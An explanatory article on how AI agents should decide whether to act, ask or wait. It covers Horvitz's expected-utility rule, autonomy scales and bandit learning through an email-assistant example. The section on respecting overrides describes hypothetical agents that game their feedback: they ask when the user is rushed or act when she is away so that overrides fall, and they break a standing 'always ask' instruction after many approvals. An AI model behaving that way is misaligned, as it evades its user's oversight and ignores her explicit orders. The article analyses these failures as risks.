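# Learning how much initiative an AI agent should take from user feedback

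## The question: how much an agent should do without being told

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks through other software, such as reading a mailbox, filling in a form, changing a calendar or paying a bill. Its builders and users must decide how much it should do without an instruction. If it does too little, users have to remember to ask for its help, but if it does too much, it may do things nobody wanted, such as sending unwanted letters. People differ in where they would draw the line, so one natural idea is to let the agent learn the right amount from its user's reactions. Work on this idea draws on decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. It also raises an old concern in AI safety about whether people can stop and correct the systems they use.

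An assistant that reads a user's email has three options when a colleague asks to meet on Thursday to go over the budget. It can wait, leaving the message for the user. It can ask, with a prompt such as "Schedule this for Thursday at 2?" Or it can act, entering the meeting in the calendar and sending the colleague an invitation. In 1999, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, described an assistant for this job, with a rule that picks whichever option has the highest expected benefit for the user.

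Suppose the assistant starts by asking about every such message. On Monday the user, Ana, clicks yes to the budget meeting. On Tuesday the assistant asks about a webinar that a software vendor is promoting, and she never answers. Over the next weeks she says yes to eleven requests from colleagues, so the assistant books the twelfth without asking, and she leaves the booking alone. Then a client proposes a call. The assistant books that too, and Ana cancels it within a minute.

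An assistant that learns from these reactions will lean towards acting on colleagues' messages, waiting on vendors' and asking about clients', which is roughly what people would want. But the cancellation is ambiguous. Ana may not have wanted the call, or she may have wanted it but objected to a machine writing to her client. The assistant should behave differently next time depending on which it was.

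By late 2026 such assistants are consumer products. On 2 December OpenAI opened its "dots", previously limited to a $100 plan, to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases unprompted, through whatever accounts its user connects. Meta's rival product, Muse, asks permission before steps such as sending a message or buying something, according to *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), a paper on personal agents. Some makers also train their agents on how users respond. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, turns users' reactions into reward signals and can ship a retrained agent every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

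According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot "learns how you like to work", and its user chooses what it can do on its own and can pause it at any time. What the dot learns can conflict with what the user chose. After months of approvals, the dot may have learned that its user likes quick bookings, even though the user once chose never to let it book on its own. Resolving such a case requires a few distinctions that people blur in everyday talk about "autonomous" agents.

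### Initiative, capability and level of autonomy

Initiative is how much an agent does without being told to in the case at hand. Ana gave the assistant a general instruction to deal with her mail when she installed it, but she did not tell it to book this call, so booking it would count as initiative.

Researchers often use the word "proactive" here. Lee (2026), in *Proactive Computing*, a survey of the field, applies it to systems that infer a user's situation, anticipate needs or risks, and start to inform or act without an explicit request. Lee is careful to separate this from prediction. A program may put the chance that Ana wants the meeting at 80 percent and do nothing with the number. Initiative begins when the estimate leads to a question or a booking. (Asking counts, since nobody requested the question.)

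Initiative also comes in degrees. In the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided in advance which steps an assistant could take on its own. In one item, the assistant had to pay a fee of under $40 to finish an errand the user had given it. In another, the assistant bought an optional add-on because it might make a trip smoother. The user asked for neither payment, but the errand required only the fee.

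Capability, meaning what the agent can do at all, is separate from initiative. An assistant that can arrange a ten-person meeting across four time zones may still do nothing until Ana presses a button, while a crude filter that declines every invitation after 6 p.m. takes plenty of initiative with hardly any capability. Feng and colleagues (2025) make the same point about autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, arguing that even with a fixed set of capabilities, the developer still decides how far the agent works without its user.

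A level of autonomy is a rule on how far the agent may go before a person must approve, supervise or take over. It is easiest to distinguish from initiative when one is high and the other is low. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot shows high initiative because nobody asked it to look, but its level of autonomy is low at the refund step because it needs the user's approval. The opposite combination would occur if Ana typed "sort out Thursday's meeting with the whole team" and the assistant sent nine emails and moved two other appointments without checking with her. Its initiative would be low because it was following her instruction, but its level of autonomy would be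 high because it had a great deal of latitude in carrying it out.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well personal agents remember their users' preferences about working together, has separate settings for what the agent may do before it obtains approval and for whether it contacts the user when no request is open. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (Zepf, Stampf and colleagues, 2026), a study of in-car assistants, describes proactivity as a layer of initiative that sits on top of autonomy and requires some of it. That seems right for acting but less so for asking, since an assistant that is only allowed to ask can still ask a great deal.

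In practice, the level of autonomy determines which actions an agent can choose from. If a person must approve every invitation an assistant sends, the assistant can only learn when to ask and when to keep quiet.

### A scale of autonomy levels

Engineers have graded machines in this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work to the car industry's levels of driving automation. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user. The last column below applies their scale to the email assistant.

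| Level | User's role | What the user can do | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; approves any suggestion before the agent carries it out | Shows a "schedule this" button and books only when Ana presses it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; edits what the agent does and takes over at any point | Drafts the invitation while Ana checks dates; either can finish the job |
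| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, pauses the agent, requests changes; may have no direct way to take over | Plans the week's meetings and checks with Ana whom to put first |
| 4 | Approver | Says in advance which steps need approval; answers when the agent meets an obstacle or a consequential step | Books routine meetings and seeks a yes before writing to a client |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log; can only switch the whole agent off | Runs the calendar alone |

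At each higher level in the table, the user has fewer and less precise ways to step in. At level 2 Ana can rewrite the invitation herself. At level 3 she may have to message the assistant and hope that it makes the change she meant, and at level 5 she cannot correct one booking without shutting everything down. Feng and colleagues do not treat the higher levels as better. They grant that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, and they worry that at level 4 a user who has stopped paying attention will rubber-stamp whatever comes up.

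Different scales can use the same label differently. Morris and colleagues call the AI a consultant at Level 2 of their earlier scale, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), whereas Feng and colleagues call the user the consultant. The in-car scale from Zepf and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 4, also has a useful level that the table lacks, where the system performs the task "pending user veto". For the email assistant, this would mean announcing that the invitation will go out in ten minutes unless Ana stops it.

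Zepf and colleagues asked 126 people to choose suitable levels on their scale for 14 car functions. Most functions averaged between level 1, where the system only suggests, and level 2, where it acts with approval. Weather updates averaged 2.77 and starting a film averaged 0.53. These are stated preferences about cars, mostly from people living in Germany, so the numbers surely do not carry over to email. The more relevant result is that a function's characteristics, such as its safety risk or how often people repeat it, helped to rank functions by suitable level, but predictions for individual users remained uncertain. A designer can guess that booking lunch with a colleague deserves more latitude than writing to a client, but the assistant has to learn from Ana how much latitude she wants.

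### Orders and scores

The assistant can learn only from Ana's behaviour, which includes orders. An override is a user action that stops, reverses or replaces what the agent chose. She overrides the assistant when she presses cancel before an invitation goes out, when she deletes a meeting an hour after it appeared, and when she turns a video call into a phone call.

A standing instruction is an override she means to apply to future cases. After the episode with the client, she might type "never send an invitation without asking me". Products already support such instructions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules" that users set, along with a separate check before a dot acts. In the study of permission policies, participants could choose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for a kind of action, and "Never" blocked it for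 the rest of the session.

A satisfaction signal is any reaction that the system uses as a score, such as an acceptance, a rejection, a rating, a complaint or silence. The email assistant might record +1 when Ana leaves a booking in place for a day and -1 when she deletes it.

A single click can be both an instruction and a rating, and most of the difficulty starts there. Ana's cancellation is a command about this meeting, and it also goes into the log as a score of minus one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide for people who build agents, lists both thumbs up and down and instructions such as "Always ask before X" as feedback that helps an agent improve. For approvals, the guide allows the user to set the threshold ("always ask before sending emails") or the system to learn it, so that an agent whose user always approves web searches stops asking about them.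 Each method is sensible on its own, but they conflict when Ana has told the assistant always to ask and then approves forty requests in a row.

### What a bandit learner does

The simplest learner that fits the email assistant is a bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In the bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines, each with its own unknown payout rate. Every pull costs a coin and gives information about that machine only. The gambler wants to play the best machine as often as possible but can find out which one it is only by spending coins on the others too.

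In the assistant's case, the slot machines are its three options, waiting, asking and acting, and Ana's reaction is the payout. A contextual bandit takes the situation into account before it chooses (who wrote, what about, how full Thursday is), so it can learn to favour acting when a colleague writes and asking when a client does. It sees only the result of the option it picked, so if it waits, it never finds out how Ana would have reacted to a booking. It therefore has to try an option that does not currently look best now and then, which researchers call exploration. A gambler who explores risks a coin, but the assistant may send a client an invitation that Ana would never have sent.

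A bandit also relies on the assumption that today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's situation, which is true of slot machines but often not of people. After the thirtieth question in a week, for example, Ana may start clicking yes without reading. In the basic method, the learner receives whatever she does as a number, so it can't follow an order unless the designer builds a separate way for it to handle commands.

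### Three tests of respect for an override

Whether an agent that learns in this way respects its user's overrides depends on what "respect" means. Three requirements make the word definite enough to check:

1. The override takes effect at once.
2. The agent does not learn to make overrides rarer, except by doing what the user wants.
3. Later data do not outvote a standing instruction.

Immediate effect concerns the case at hand. When Ana presses cancel, the invitation stays unsent, however sure the learner was that she wanted it. An assistant fails this requirement if it only records her cancellation as one low score among hundreds and carries on until the average shifts. Some actions can't be fully undone. Ana can delete the meeting, but the client has already read the email. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how people work with language models, makes the related point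 that having the final choice over whether to use an AI system's output does not give a user control over the action. This is a reason to favour a veto window, or a question, for anything that nobody can undo.

A fall in overrides is often a sign of success. Ana may delete fewer meetings because the assistant has learned that she keeps Fridays free. But the number also falls if the assistant comes to send its questions at ten to nine, when she is rushing and says yes to anything, or to make its bookings late at night, when she is not there to cancel them. Nobody has to program this behaviour, because a learner that scores well whenever nobody objects can drift towards whatever keeps people from objecting. The count of overrides is the same in either case, so checking this requirement takes other evidence of what Ana wanted, which probably makes it the hardest of the three to verify. Feng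 and colleagues raise a worse possibility, in which an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's exploits the user's inattention to win approval for increasingly risky actions.

Approving a request doesn't contradict a standing instruction to ask. Suppose Ana tells her assistant, "never send an invitation without asking me," and then approves forty invitations. She approved them because the assistant had asked. A learner could still treat the forty approvals as evidence that asking wastes her time, and send the forty-first invitation against her instruction.

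Instructions can go stale, which is a fair objection to holding to them so firmly. Ana may have written hers during a bad week with a touchy client, and by June the questions may only annoy her. The requirement allows the assistant to ask whether she wants to lift the rule, which leaves the decision to her. Asking every Monday until she gave in, however, would make overrides rarer by wearing her down. The assistant should also be as restrained in acting on old data as on new data. *When History Overrides Intent* examines whether users can revise an earlier direction and keep authority over what the system carries out. For Ana, that means her new rule has to take effect the day she writes it, even if the log already contains months of unsupervised bookings.

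## When to act, ask or wait: Horvitz's expected-utility rule

In the 1990s, user interface researchers disagreed about whether software should take any initiative. Ben Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users point at what they want, see the result at once and can reverse it. Pattie Maes favoured interface agents, programs that learn users' habits and then act for them without being asked. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records their debates at two conferences.

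Shneiderman's main concern was responsibility. He thought people would take responsibility for what a computer did only if they could follow the display and predict what came next. One of his examples, FilmFinder, showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, which a user filtered with sliders and buttons. Maes replied that the web was too large and changeable to display that way. She also said that people with too much to do delegate, and that she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

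Maes called the two approaches complementary and agreed that users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman, in turn, conceded "half a point" on software that adapts out of sight, as a car engine does, as long as the driver can still predict what the pedal will do. He kept his doubts and illustrated them with photographs someone had taken of one of the debates with his autofocus camera. It had focused on the poster behind the speakers, spoiling nearly every picture.

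These concessions don't settle what to do about a particular email. Ana may want both to stay in control and to delegate, but her assistant still has to book the budget meeting, ask her about it or leave it alone. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treated this choice as a decision under uncertainty that a program could make separately for each message. Horvitz thought the agents of the time misjudged what users wanted, took too little account of the downsides of acting, chose bad moments and gave people too few ways to steer them.

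### LookOut, the test case

LookOut was an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When the user opened a message, it processed the header, subject and body and estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead. Going ahead meant finding a date and time in the text, opening the calendar and filling in an appointment form, which the user could correct and save. (If a message from yesterday proposed meeting "tomorrow", LookOut filled in today's date.)

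Horvitz listed twelve principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, in which a person and a program can each take the next step. The principles about initiative deal with the program's uncertainty about the user's goal. The program should estimate that uncertainty and take it into account when deciding what to do. It can ask the user when the uncertainty is large enough to matter, as long as the designer has accounted for the annoyance of needless questions. It should also do less when it is less sure. For example, when LookOut could not find a definite time in a message, it opened the calendar to the right week and left the user to make the appointment.

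Horvitz based other principles on the assumption that the program will sometimes be wrong. Users should be able to start and stop it quickly, and a bad guess should cause them little trouble. In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asked aloud whether the user wanted help, and the user could answer "not now" or "go away". Horvitz wanted the character to be as courteous as a good butler, so if the user ignored it, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long it waited before leaving depended on how likely the user was to want the help.

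Users who wanted no uninvited help could put LookOut in manual mode, where it acted only when they clicked its icon. They could also have it show a red check mark whenever it would have acted on its own. This seems a good idea for any agent, since it lets users see how well the agent judges when to act before they let it act on its own.

### Deriving the action threshold

Suppose for now that the assistant can only act or wait. Let p be the probability that Ana wants the meeting, given the message in front of her. She either wants it or doesn't, and the assistant either books it or doesn't, so there are four outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The table below uses invented values for Ana and includes a row for asking, which is discussed later.

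| | Ana wants the meeting | Ana does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 |

The best result is booking a meeting the user wants, and the worst is booking one she doesn't want. If the assistant waits when she wanted the meeting, she has to book it herself and may forget, so that outcome has a utility of 0.3. If it waits when she didn't want the meeting, almost nothing has gone wrong.

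The expected utility of an option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely each is:

- Acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- Waiting: p × 0.3 + (1 − p) × 0.9 = 0.9 − 0.6p

The expected utility of acting rises with p and that of waiting falls, so the two lines cross once. Setting them equal gives 1.6p = 0.9, or p = 0.5625. This is the action threshold when the assistant has only these two options. Above it, the assistant should book the meeting, and below it, the assistant should leave the message alone.

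The same algebra works for any four utilities. Let L be the loss from an unwanted booking, u(wait, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), and let M be the loss from missing a wanted one, u(act, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). The threshold is L / (L + M), which for Ana is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7). It depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If an unwanted booking is twice as bad as a missed one, the assistant should act only when the probability that the booking is wanted is above two-thirds. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90 percent.

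The losses, and therefore the threshold, change with the situation. In Horvitz's example, an unwanted action is more disruptive to a user who is deep in another task, so the program should be surer before it acts. The threshold is lower on a large screen, where an unneeded calendar window covers less of the user's work. It is also lower when the user is in a rush, because missing a wanted service then does more harm.

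### Adding the question

Asking is a compromise between acting and waiting. If Ana wants the meeting, a question is a little worse than finding it already booked (0.85 against 1), because she has to stop and answer. If she doesn't want it, a question is much better than an unwanted invitation (0.7 against 0) but more annoying than silence (0.9). The expected utility of asking is 0.85p + 0.7(1 − p), or 0.7 + 0.15p.

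Asking beats waiting when 0.7 + 0.15p is greater than 0.9 − 0.6p, which means p is above 0.27. Acting beats asking when p is greater than 0.7 + 0.15p, which means p is above 0.82. So the assistant waits when p is below 0.27, asks when it is between 0.27 and 0.82, and acts when it is above 0.82. The option of asking raises the action threshold from 0.56 to 0.82 because the assistant can now ask when it is unsure, instead of having to choose between acting and waiting.

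Three of Ana's messages show how this works out. The highest value in each row is in bold.

| Message | p | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's webinar | 0.1 | **0.84** | 0.715 | 0.1 |
| Client's call | 0.5 | 0.6 | **0.775** | 0.5 |
| Colleague's budget meeting | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.835 | **0.9** |

Now suppose that Ana is finishing a report and a needless question would annoy her more, so u(ask, unwanted) falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The assistant should then ask only when the probability that she wants the action is between about 0.42 and 0.77. If u(ask, unwanted) fell below about 0.19, asking would never be best, and the assistant should act when the probability is above 0.56 and wait when it is below.

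At the upper end of the range, an assistant that is 80 percent sure Ana wants a meeting asks first if she is free but books without asking if she is busy. This happens because only the utility of asking has changed. A busy user probably also minds an unwanted booking more, as Horvitz points out, and may not notice it in time to cancel. If u(act, unwanted) also falls to −0.3 (utilities can be negative, since only the differences between them matter), the action threshold rises to 0.84 and the assistant asks after all. A designer who lowers the utility of asking for busy users, but forgets to lower the utility of unwanted actions, will have built an assistant that acts without asking more often when users are less likely to catch its mistakes.

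### What LookOut learned and what it left to the user

The rule needs a probability and a set of utilities, which LookOut got in different ways. It learned the probability from examples. Its developers trained a support vector machine, a standard method for classifying text, on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut then kept collecting examples from its user. If the user opened a message and used the calendar within a set time, LookOut stored that message as relevant.

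LookOut also learned when to step in. Horvitz and his team measured how long people read a message before turning to the calendar, and found that this time increased with message length and then levelled off. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with longer messages, up to several seconds for a long email. It came with a default timing model, but it could fit a personal one from records of when its user had scheduled things without its help. Users could instead set a fixed delay.

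LookOut came with default utilities, which users could replace, and it recalculated the thresholds from the values they entered. Users could also set the two thresholds directly and choose how often LookOut retrained on the data it had collected.

A user who sets a threshold also sets a ratio of losses, even if they don't think of it that way. If Ana says that the assistant must be 95 percent sure before it books without asking, she implies that the loss from making an unwanted booking instead of asking is 19 times the loss from asking instead of making a wanted booking. Most people would find the percentage easier to choose than the ratio, though probably few would choose either carefully.

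Under this arrangement, Ana's behaviour could change LookOut's estimate of how often she wanted meetings, but not how much weight it gave to a mistake. Some newer agents don't keep the two separate, because they learn their thresholds from what users accept. Even with this separation, if Ana scheduled forty client calls in a row, the estimated probability for the next one might pass the action threshold of 0.82, and LookOut would book it without asking even though she had never changed the settings. To prevent this, she would have to set the threshold at 1, which no estimate could exceed.

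### What an interruption costs

The utilities for asking are probably the hardest to estimate. They depend on the cost of interruption, which is the time, attention and patience the user loses when the agent asks or intrudes. For a meeting Ana doesn't want, this cost is the difference between the utilities of waiting and asking, which is 0.2 when she is free and 0.4 when she is busy.

Horvitz spent several years trying to measure the cost of interrupting a user. In 2003, he and Apacible expressed it in dollars in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* by asking people what they would pay to avoid a given kind of interruption in a given state. A program that is unsure of the user's state can average these amounts, weighting each by the probability of that state. If there is a 70 percent chance that Ana would pay a dollar to avoid a prompt, and a 30 percent chance that she wouldn't mind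 it at all, the expected cost of interrupting her is 70 cents.

To estimate how disruptive an interruption would be, researchers recorded office workers at their desks for five hours each, in one-hour sessions. The workers then watched the video and rated each stretch of time as high, medium or low disruption. A statistical model learned to predict these ratings from computer activity, calendar entries, and the camera and microphone recordings. It was right 73 percent of the time for one person and 64 percent for another. Always guessing the person's most common rating would have been right 53 and 37 percent of the time.

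When Horvitz and Apacible swapped the two people's models, accuracy fell to 28 and 32 percent, worse than the simple guess. A model built from three people's pooled data did much better, at 55 and 66 percent. The sample was tiny, but it suggests that an assistant can't learn which moments are bad for Ana from just one other user, and needs data from either Ana herself or many people.

Asking users for data can itself annoy them. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) described a program that learned when its user was busy by popping up at intervals to ask. After several weeks, it could predict the answers of four colleagues with 70 to 87 percent accuracy. They said they found the pop-ups "somewhat annoying".

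People may also misjudge how much time they lose to an interruption. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged 2,267 hours of computer use by 27 people at Microsoft over two weeks. The participants received about four email alerts an hour and, for 41 percent of the alerts, switched to their email within 15 seconds. After an email alert, they spent an average of nine and a half minutes on email and other diversions before returning to any of the programs they had left. Those who had switched at once then took another sixteen and a half minutes to pick up the interrupted work properly. In interviews, participants felt in control of when they switched but seemed largely unaware of how long they stayed away.

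These figures surely overstate how much time a user loses to a one-click question about a meeting. An email alert invites the user to open a full inbox, individual times vary enormously around the averages, and some of the people who switched may have been ready for a break. Still, the finding is a problem for a method that asks people to put a price on an interruption. If Ana thinks a prompt takes five seconds of her time when it actually takes ten minutes, the assistant will ask too often by her own standards.

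*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) restates Horvitz's rule for programming agents. The agent can notify, ask a question, draft or stay silent, and it picks the option with the highest expected payoff after subtracting the cost of interrupting the developer. The paper proposes estimating that cost without asking the developer, using signals such as typing speed, whether tests are running, and how often the developer has recently dismissed or postponed a prompt.

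### Scoring the effort that questions demand

Horvitz's early work on interruption was mostly about timing, but an AI agent's questions also differ in how much work they take to answer. Ana can answer "Thursday at 2?" in a second, but "What are your constraints for client meetings this quarter?" could take her half an hour, and she might not know the answer.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, built a training environment, UserVille, that puts a price on such differences. They took precise tasks, such as detailed bug reports, and had a language model rewrite them as vague requests. Another language model played the user, with the full version in hand, and sorted each of the agent's questions by effort:

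- A question is low effort if the original request already contains the answer.
- It is medium effort if the user has to think about it and then can't answer.
- It is high effort if the user would have to go and do some work, such as reading through code.

The agent lost 0.1 points for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one, and gained 0.05 if all its questions were low effort. Its total reward also included points for completing the task and for following the user's stated preferences, such as getting only one question at a time.

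On a task of finding the faulty functions in a program, this training raised the share of low-effort sessions from 44 to 76 percent. The agent's accuracy also rose, from 39 to 56 on a 100-point scale. When Sun and colleagues left out the effort score, the share of low-effort sessions fell from 44 to 38 percent. The trained agent had also learned something like Horvitz's rule without anyone programming it in. When requests for this task were vague, it went from asking in half of the sessions to asking in all of them, but it still seldom asked when requests were precise.

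With penalties, the agent asked fewer questions, and a larger share of them were good. In a preliminary test without penalties or bonus, it averaged 4.65 questions, half of them good. With penalties alone it averaged 0.81 questions, 90 percent of them good, and adding the bonus raised this to 1.10 questions and 93 percent. A designer who sets the penalties and bonus therefore also sets how often the agent asks questions, just as Ana would by changing u(ask, unwanted).

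Real people found the trained agent's questions harder than the simulated users had. In a study with 33 programmers, participants thought the agent asked about the right number of questions in 79 percent of sessions. They rated it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the model it started from and 3.79 for GPT-5. But it asked more high-effort questions than the other two, and some participants called its questions excessive or generic. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the gap between simulated and real effort.

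Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, checked their measure of user burden against human judgment before relying on it. Each question adds one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the higher-scoring conversation more tiring 75 percent of the time. Pointless questions explained most of this agreement, and question length explained hardly any. Asking Ana to confirm a time she has already given would therefore bother her more than a long question that only she can answer.

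They then capped the number of questions that eight language models could ask simulated customers. A limit of one question per task cut the demand on the customers' attention by 73 percent, and a limit of three cut it by 36 percent, while the models kept 86 to 94 percent of their task scores. Those scores somewhat understate the effect of the limits, because the models could earn much of the score without asking anything. Of the part of the score that came from asking, the models kept 49 percent with one question and 80 percent with three.

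Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter much closer to Horvitz's rule, which allowed a question only if its estimated information gain outweighed the burden of asking. It did not reduce the demand on the user's attention at all, and the questions it allowed were less worthwhile on average than those asked by a model with no limit. This was only one version of such a filter, but the result illustrates a risk of the rule. Expected utility is easy to calculate, but it leads to bad decisions if the agent's estimates of what a question is worth are bad. A crude cap worked better here because it doesn't need those estimates.

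A cap also limits the combined burden of questions, whereas the 1999 rule treats each message on its own. The problem gets worse when several agents share one person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled a user who can answer at most one question at a time, with separate penalties for notifying the user and for requiring an answer. Each agent can search its records for the missing information, ask for it, or work on other parts of its task. They proved that no policy that treats each task separately is optimal. If Ana's travel agent has an urgent question, for example, her email assistant should hold back a question it would otherwise be right to ask. An agent with other work to do may also do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Their method, which estimates how much any two tasks would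 delay each other, cut the total penalty by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

### Mistakes that are rare and irreversible

The hardest cases for the rule are actions that the user nearly always wants but nobody can undo when they are unwanted. Suppose Ana would be happy for the assistant to send a certain kind of client invitation 98 times in 100. In the other two cases, the subject line names a rival bidder, and the harm can't be undone once the client has read it. With the utilities in the table above, 0.98 is well over the threshold of 0.82, so the assistant sends the invitation.

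A defender of the rule would rightly say that the table is wrong for this case. If a leak has a utility of −20 on Ana's scale, acting has an expected utility of 21p − 20 and beats asking only when p is above 0.993. The assistant then correctly asks. Expected utility can handle severe harms if someone has included them in the utilities.

The answer now depends on small differences that are hard to estimate. The assistant has to tell a 98 percent chance from a 99.5 percent chance, but a thousand past invitations would include only about twenty leaks to learn from, spread over many clients. If it estimates 99.5 percent when the truth is 98, it will send the invitation for an expected utility of 0.58, when asking would have given 0.85. The utilities are just as hard to set. On Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1, with the leak at 0, a needless question would be worth about 0.986 and a harmless silence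 about 0.995, and few people can judge such small differences by intuition.

The rule faces another objection even if all the numbers are right. At a true probability of 99.5 percent, an assistant following the rule sends each invitation without asking, and over a thousand invitations it will leak about five names. By Ana's own utilities, the benefit of being spared the questions slightly outweighs the harm from the leaks. She might accept that trade if someone showed it to her, but she might well say that there are some things an assistant should never do on its own, however much time it saves.

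*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that extends Horvitz's framework, builds that second attitude into the decision by treating authorisation as a hard constraint. The agent first discards any action that the user has not permitted or whose risk of severe harm is above a set limit, then compares the expected values of the rest. A separate record holds the permissions and changes only when the user verifiably grants, alters or withdraws one. Ana's past approvals can therefore raise the estimated probability but never count as permission.

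The drawback of such a constraint is that Ana will have to say yes to a great many questions. Someone also has to decide which actions it covers, and products differ in how much of that decision they leave to the user. The constraint still seems the better choice for harms that are severe and hard to predict, because it doesn't rely on the assistant to distinguish correctly between 98 and 99.5 percent.

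Tang and colleagues also account for the fact that an agent that waits can still act later, which Horvitz's basic comparison leaves out. The table values waiting on a wanted meeting at only 0.3, as though the chance to book it were gone. If the assistant could book it just as well in an hour, the value might be 0.8, and the assistant should then wait until p reaches 0.8 instead of asking once it reaches 0.27. In that hour, Ana may answer the email herself or mention that the client mustn't know who else is bidding. Once the invitation is sent, neither can change the decision, which is one more reason to hold back on anything irreversible.

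LookOut largely avoided these problems because, even when it acted without asking, it only opened a calendar and filled in a form, and the user decided whether to save the result. A modern assistant can similarly write the invitation and leave it in Ana's drafts. If she doesn't want it, she can delete it without the client seeing the subject line.

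## Choosing the level of initiative as a bandit problem

LookOut estimated how likely its users were to want an action by watching when they used their calendars. An assistant can also learn from how the user reacts to its choices, which makes its task a contextual bandit problem.

### The formal model

The problem runs in rounds, one for each message. In round t, the assistant sees a context x, such as the sender, the subject and how full Ana's week is. It picks an option a (wait, ask or act) and receives a reward r, a number that depends on her reaction, for that option only. In the standard model, as Yu, Wu and colleagues describe it in *OLIVIA* (2026), the best option for a context is the one with the highest expected reward, E[r | x, a].

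Researchers judge such a learner by its regret, the reward it lost compared with the best fixed option. If asking about each of 100 client calls would have earned 50 points and the assistant earned 44, its regret is 6. When the context matters, the comparison is with the best fixed policy, as Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) explain in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*. For Ana, that might be "book colleagues' meetings, ask about clients' calls and ignore vendors". A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of messages, so its average loss per message shrinks towards zero. (Ordinary regret takes Ana's reactions as given. A stricter measure, policy regret, counts how she would have reacted if the assistant had behaved differently all along.)

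The model also assumes that a choice doesn't affect the contexts or rewards of later rounds. Chen and colleagues point out that this allows algorithms that are simpler and need less computation than full reinforcement learning.

For email, the assumption is only roughly true, since a meeting on Thursday at 2 leaves less time free that day for the next request. Yu and colleagues depart further from it by using a bandit to choose an AI agent's next tool at each step of a task, where every choice changes what the agent sees afterwards. The agent still did better on four benchmarks than one that didn't learn, so the method can still work when the assumption is mildly violated. It would be more serious if Ana stopped reading the prompts, because her clicks would no longer measure what she wants.

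### Thompson sampling, step by step

Suppose the assistant has booked ten client calls without asking, and Ana left six in place and overrode four. It can't conclude that she wants exactly 60 percent of such calls, because ten cases are too few to distinguish 60 percent from 45 or 75. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that was first meant for clinical trials, uses this uncertainty to decide when to explore. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe a version that needs only two counts:

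1. Before it has any data, the assistant treats every acceptance rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It represents this by setting both counts to 1.
2. Each booking that Ana leaves in place adds 1 to the first count, and each one she overrides adds 1 to the second. After ten calls, the counts are 7 and 5. They define a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each acceptance rate is. Its average is 7/12, or 0.58, and 90 percent of it lies between 0.35 and 0.80.
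3. When another client proposes a call, the assistant draws one acceptance rate at random from this distribution.
4. It picks the option that would be best if that rate were the true one.
5. It updates the counts with Ana's reaction and uses the new distribution next time.

For step 4, the assistant can use the thresholds derived earlier from Ana's utilities, waiting below 0.27, acting above 0.82 and asking in between. With counts of 7 and 5, it will ask a little over 95 percent of the time, book without asking about 3 percent of the time, and wait about 1 percent of the time. These are also the probabilities, given the data so far, that each option is the best one. If Ana had left 60 bookings in place and overridden 40, the distribution would be much narrower and the assistant would almost always ask.

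A greedy learner, which always picks the option with the highest current estimate, can get stuck on an inferior option. Russo and colleagues give an example with three options that succeed 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time. If the learner starts with the worst one and succeeds twice, its estimate for that option rises above the 50 percent it assumes for the others, and it may never try them.

Choosing at random a fixed share of the time prevents this but wastes trials. In another of their examples, one option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, a second 400 times in 1,000, and a third 2 times in 5. Random exploration tries the second and third equally often, although the second has almost no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling picks the first option 82 percent of the time and the third 18 percent.

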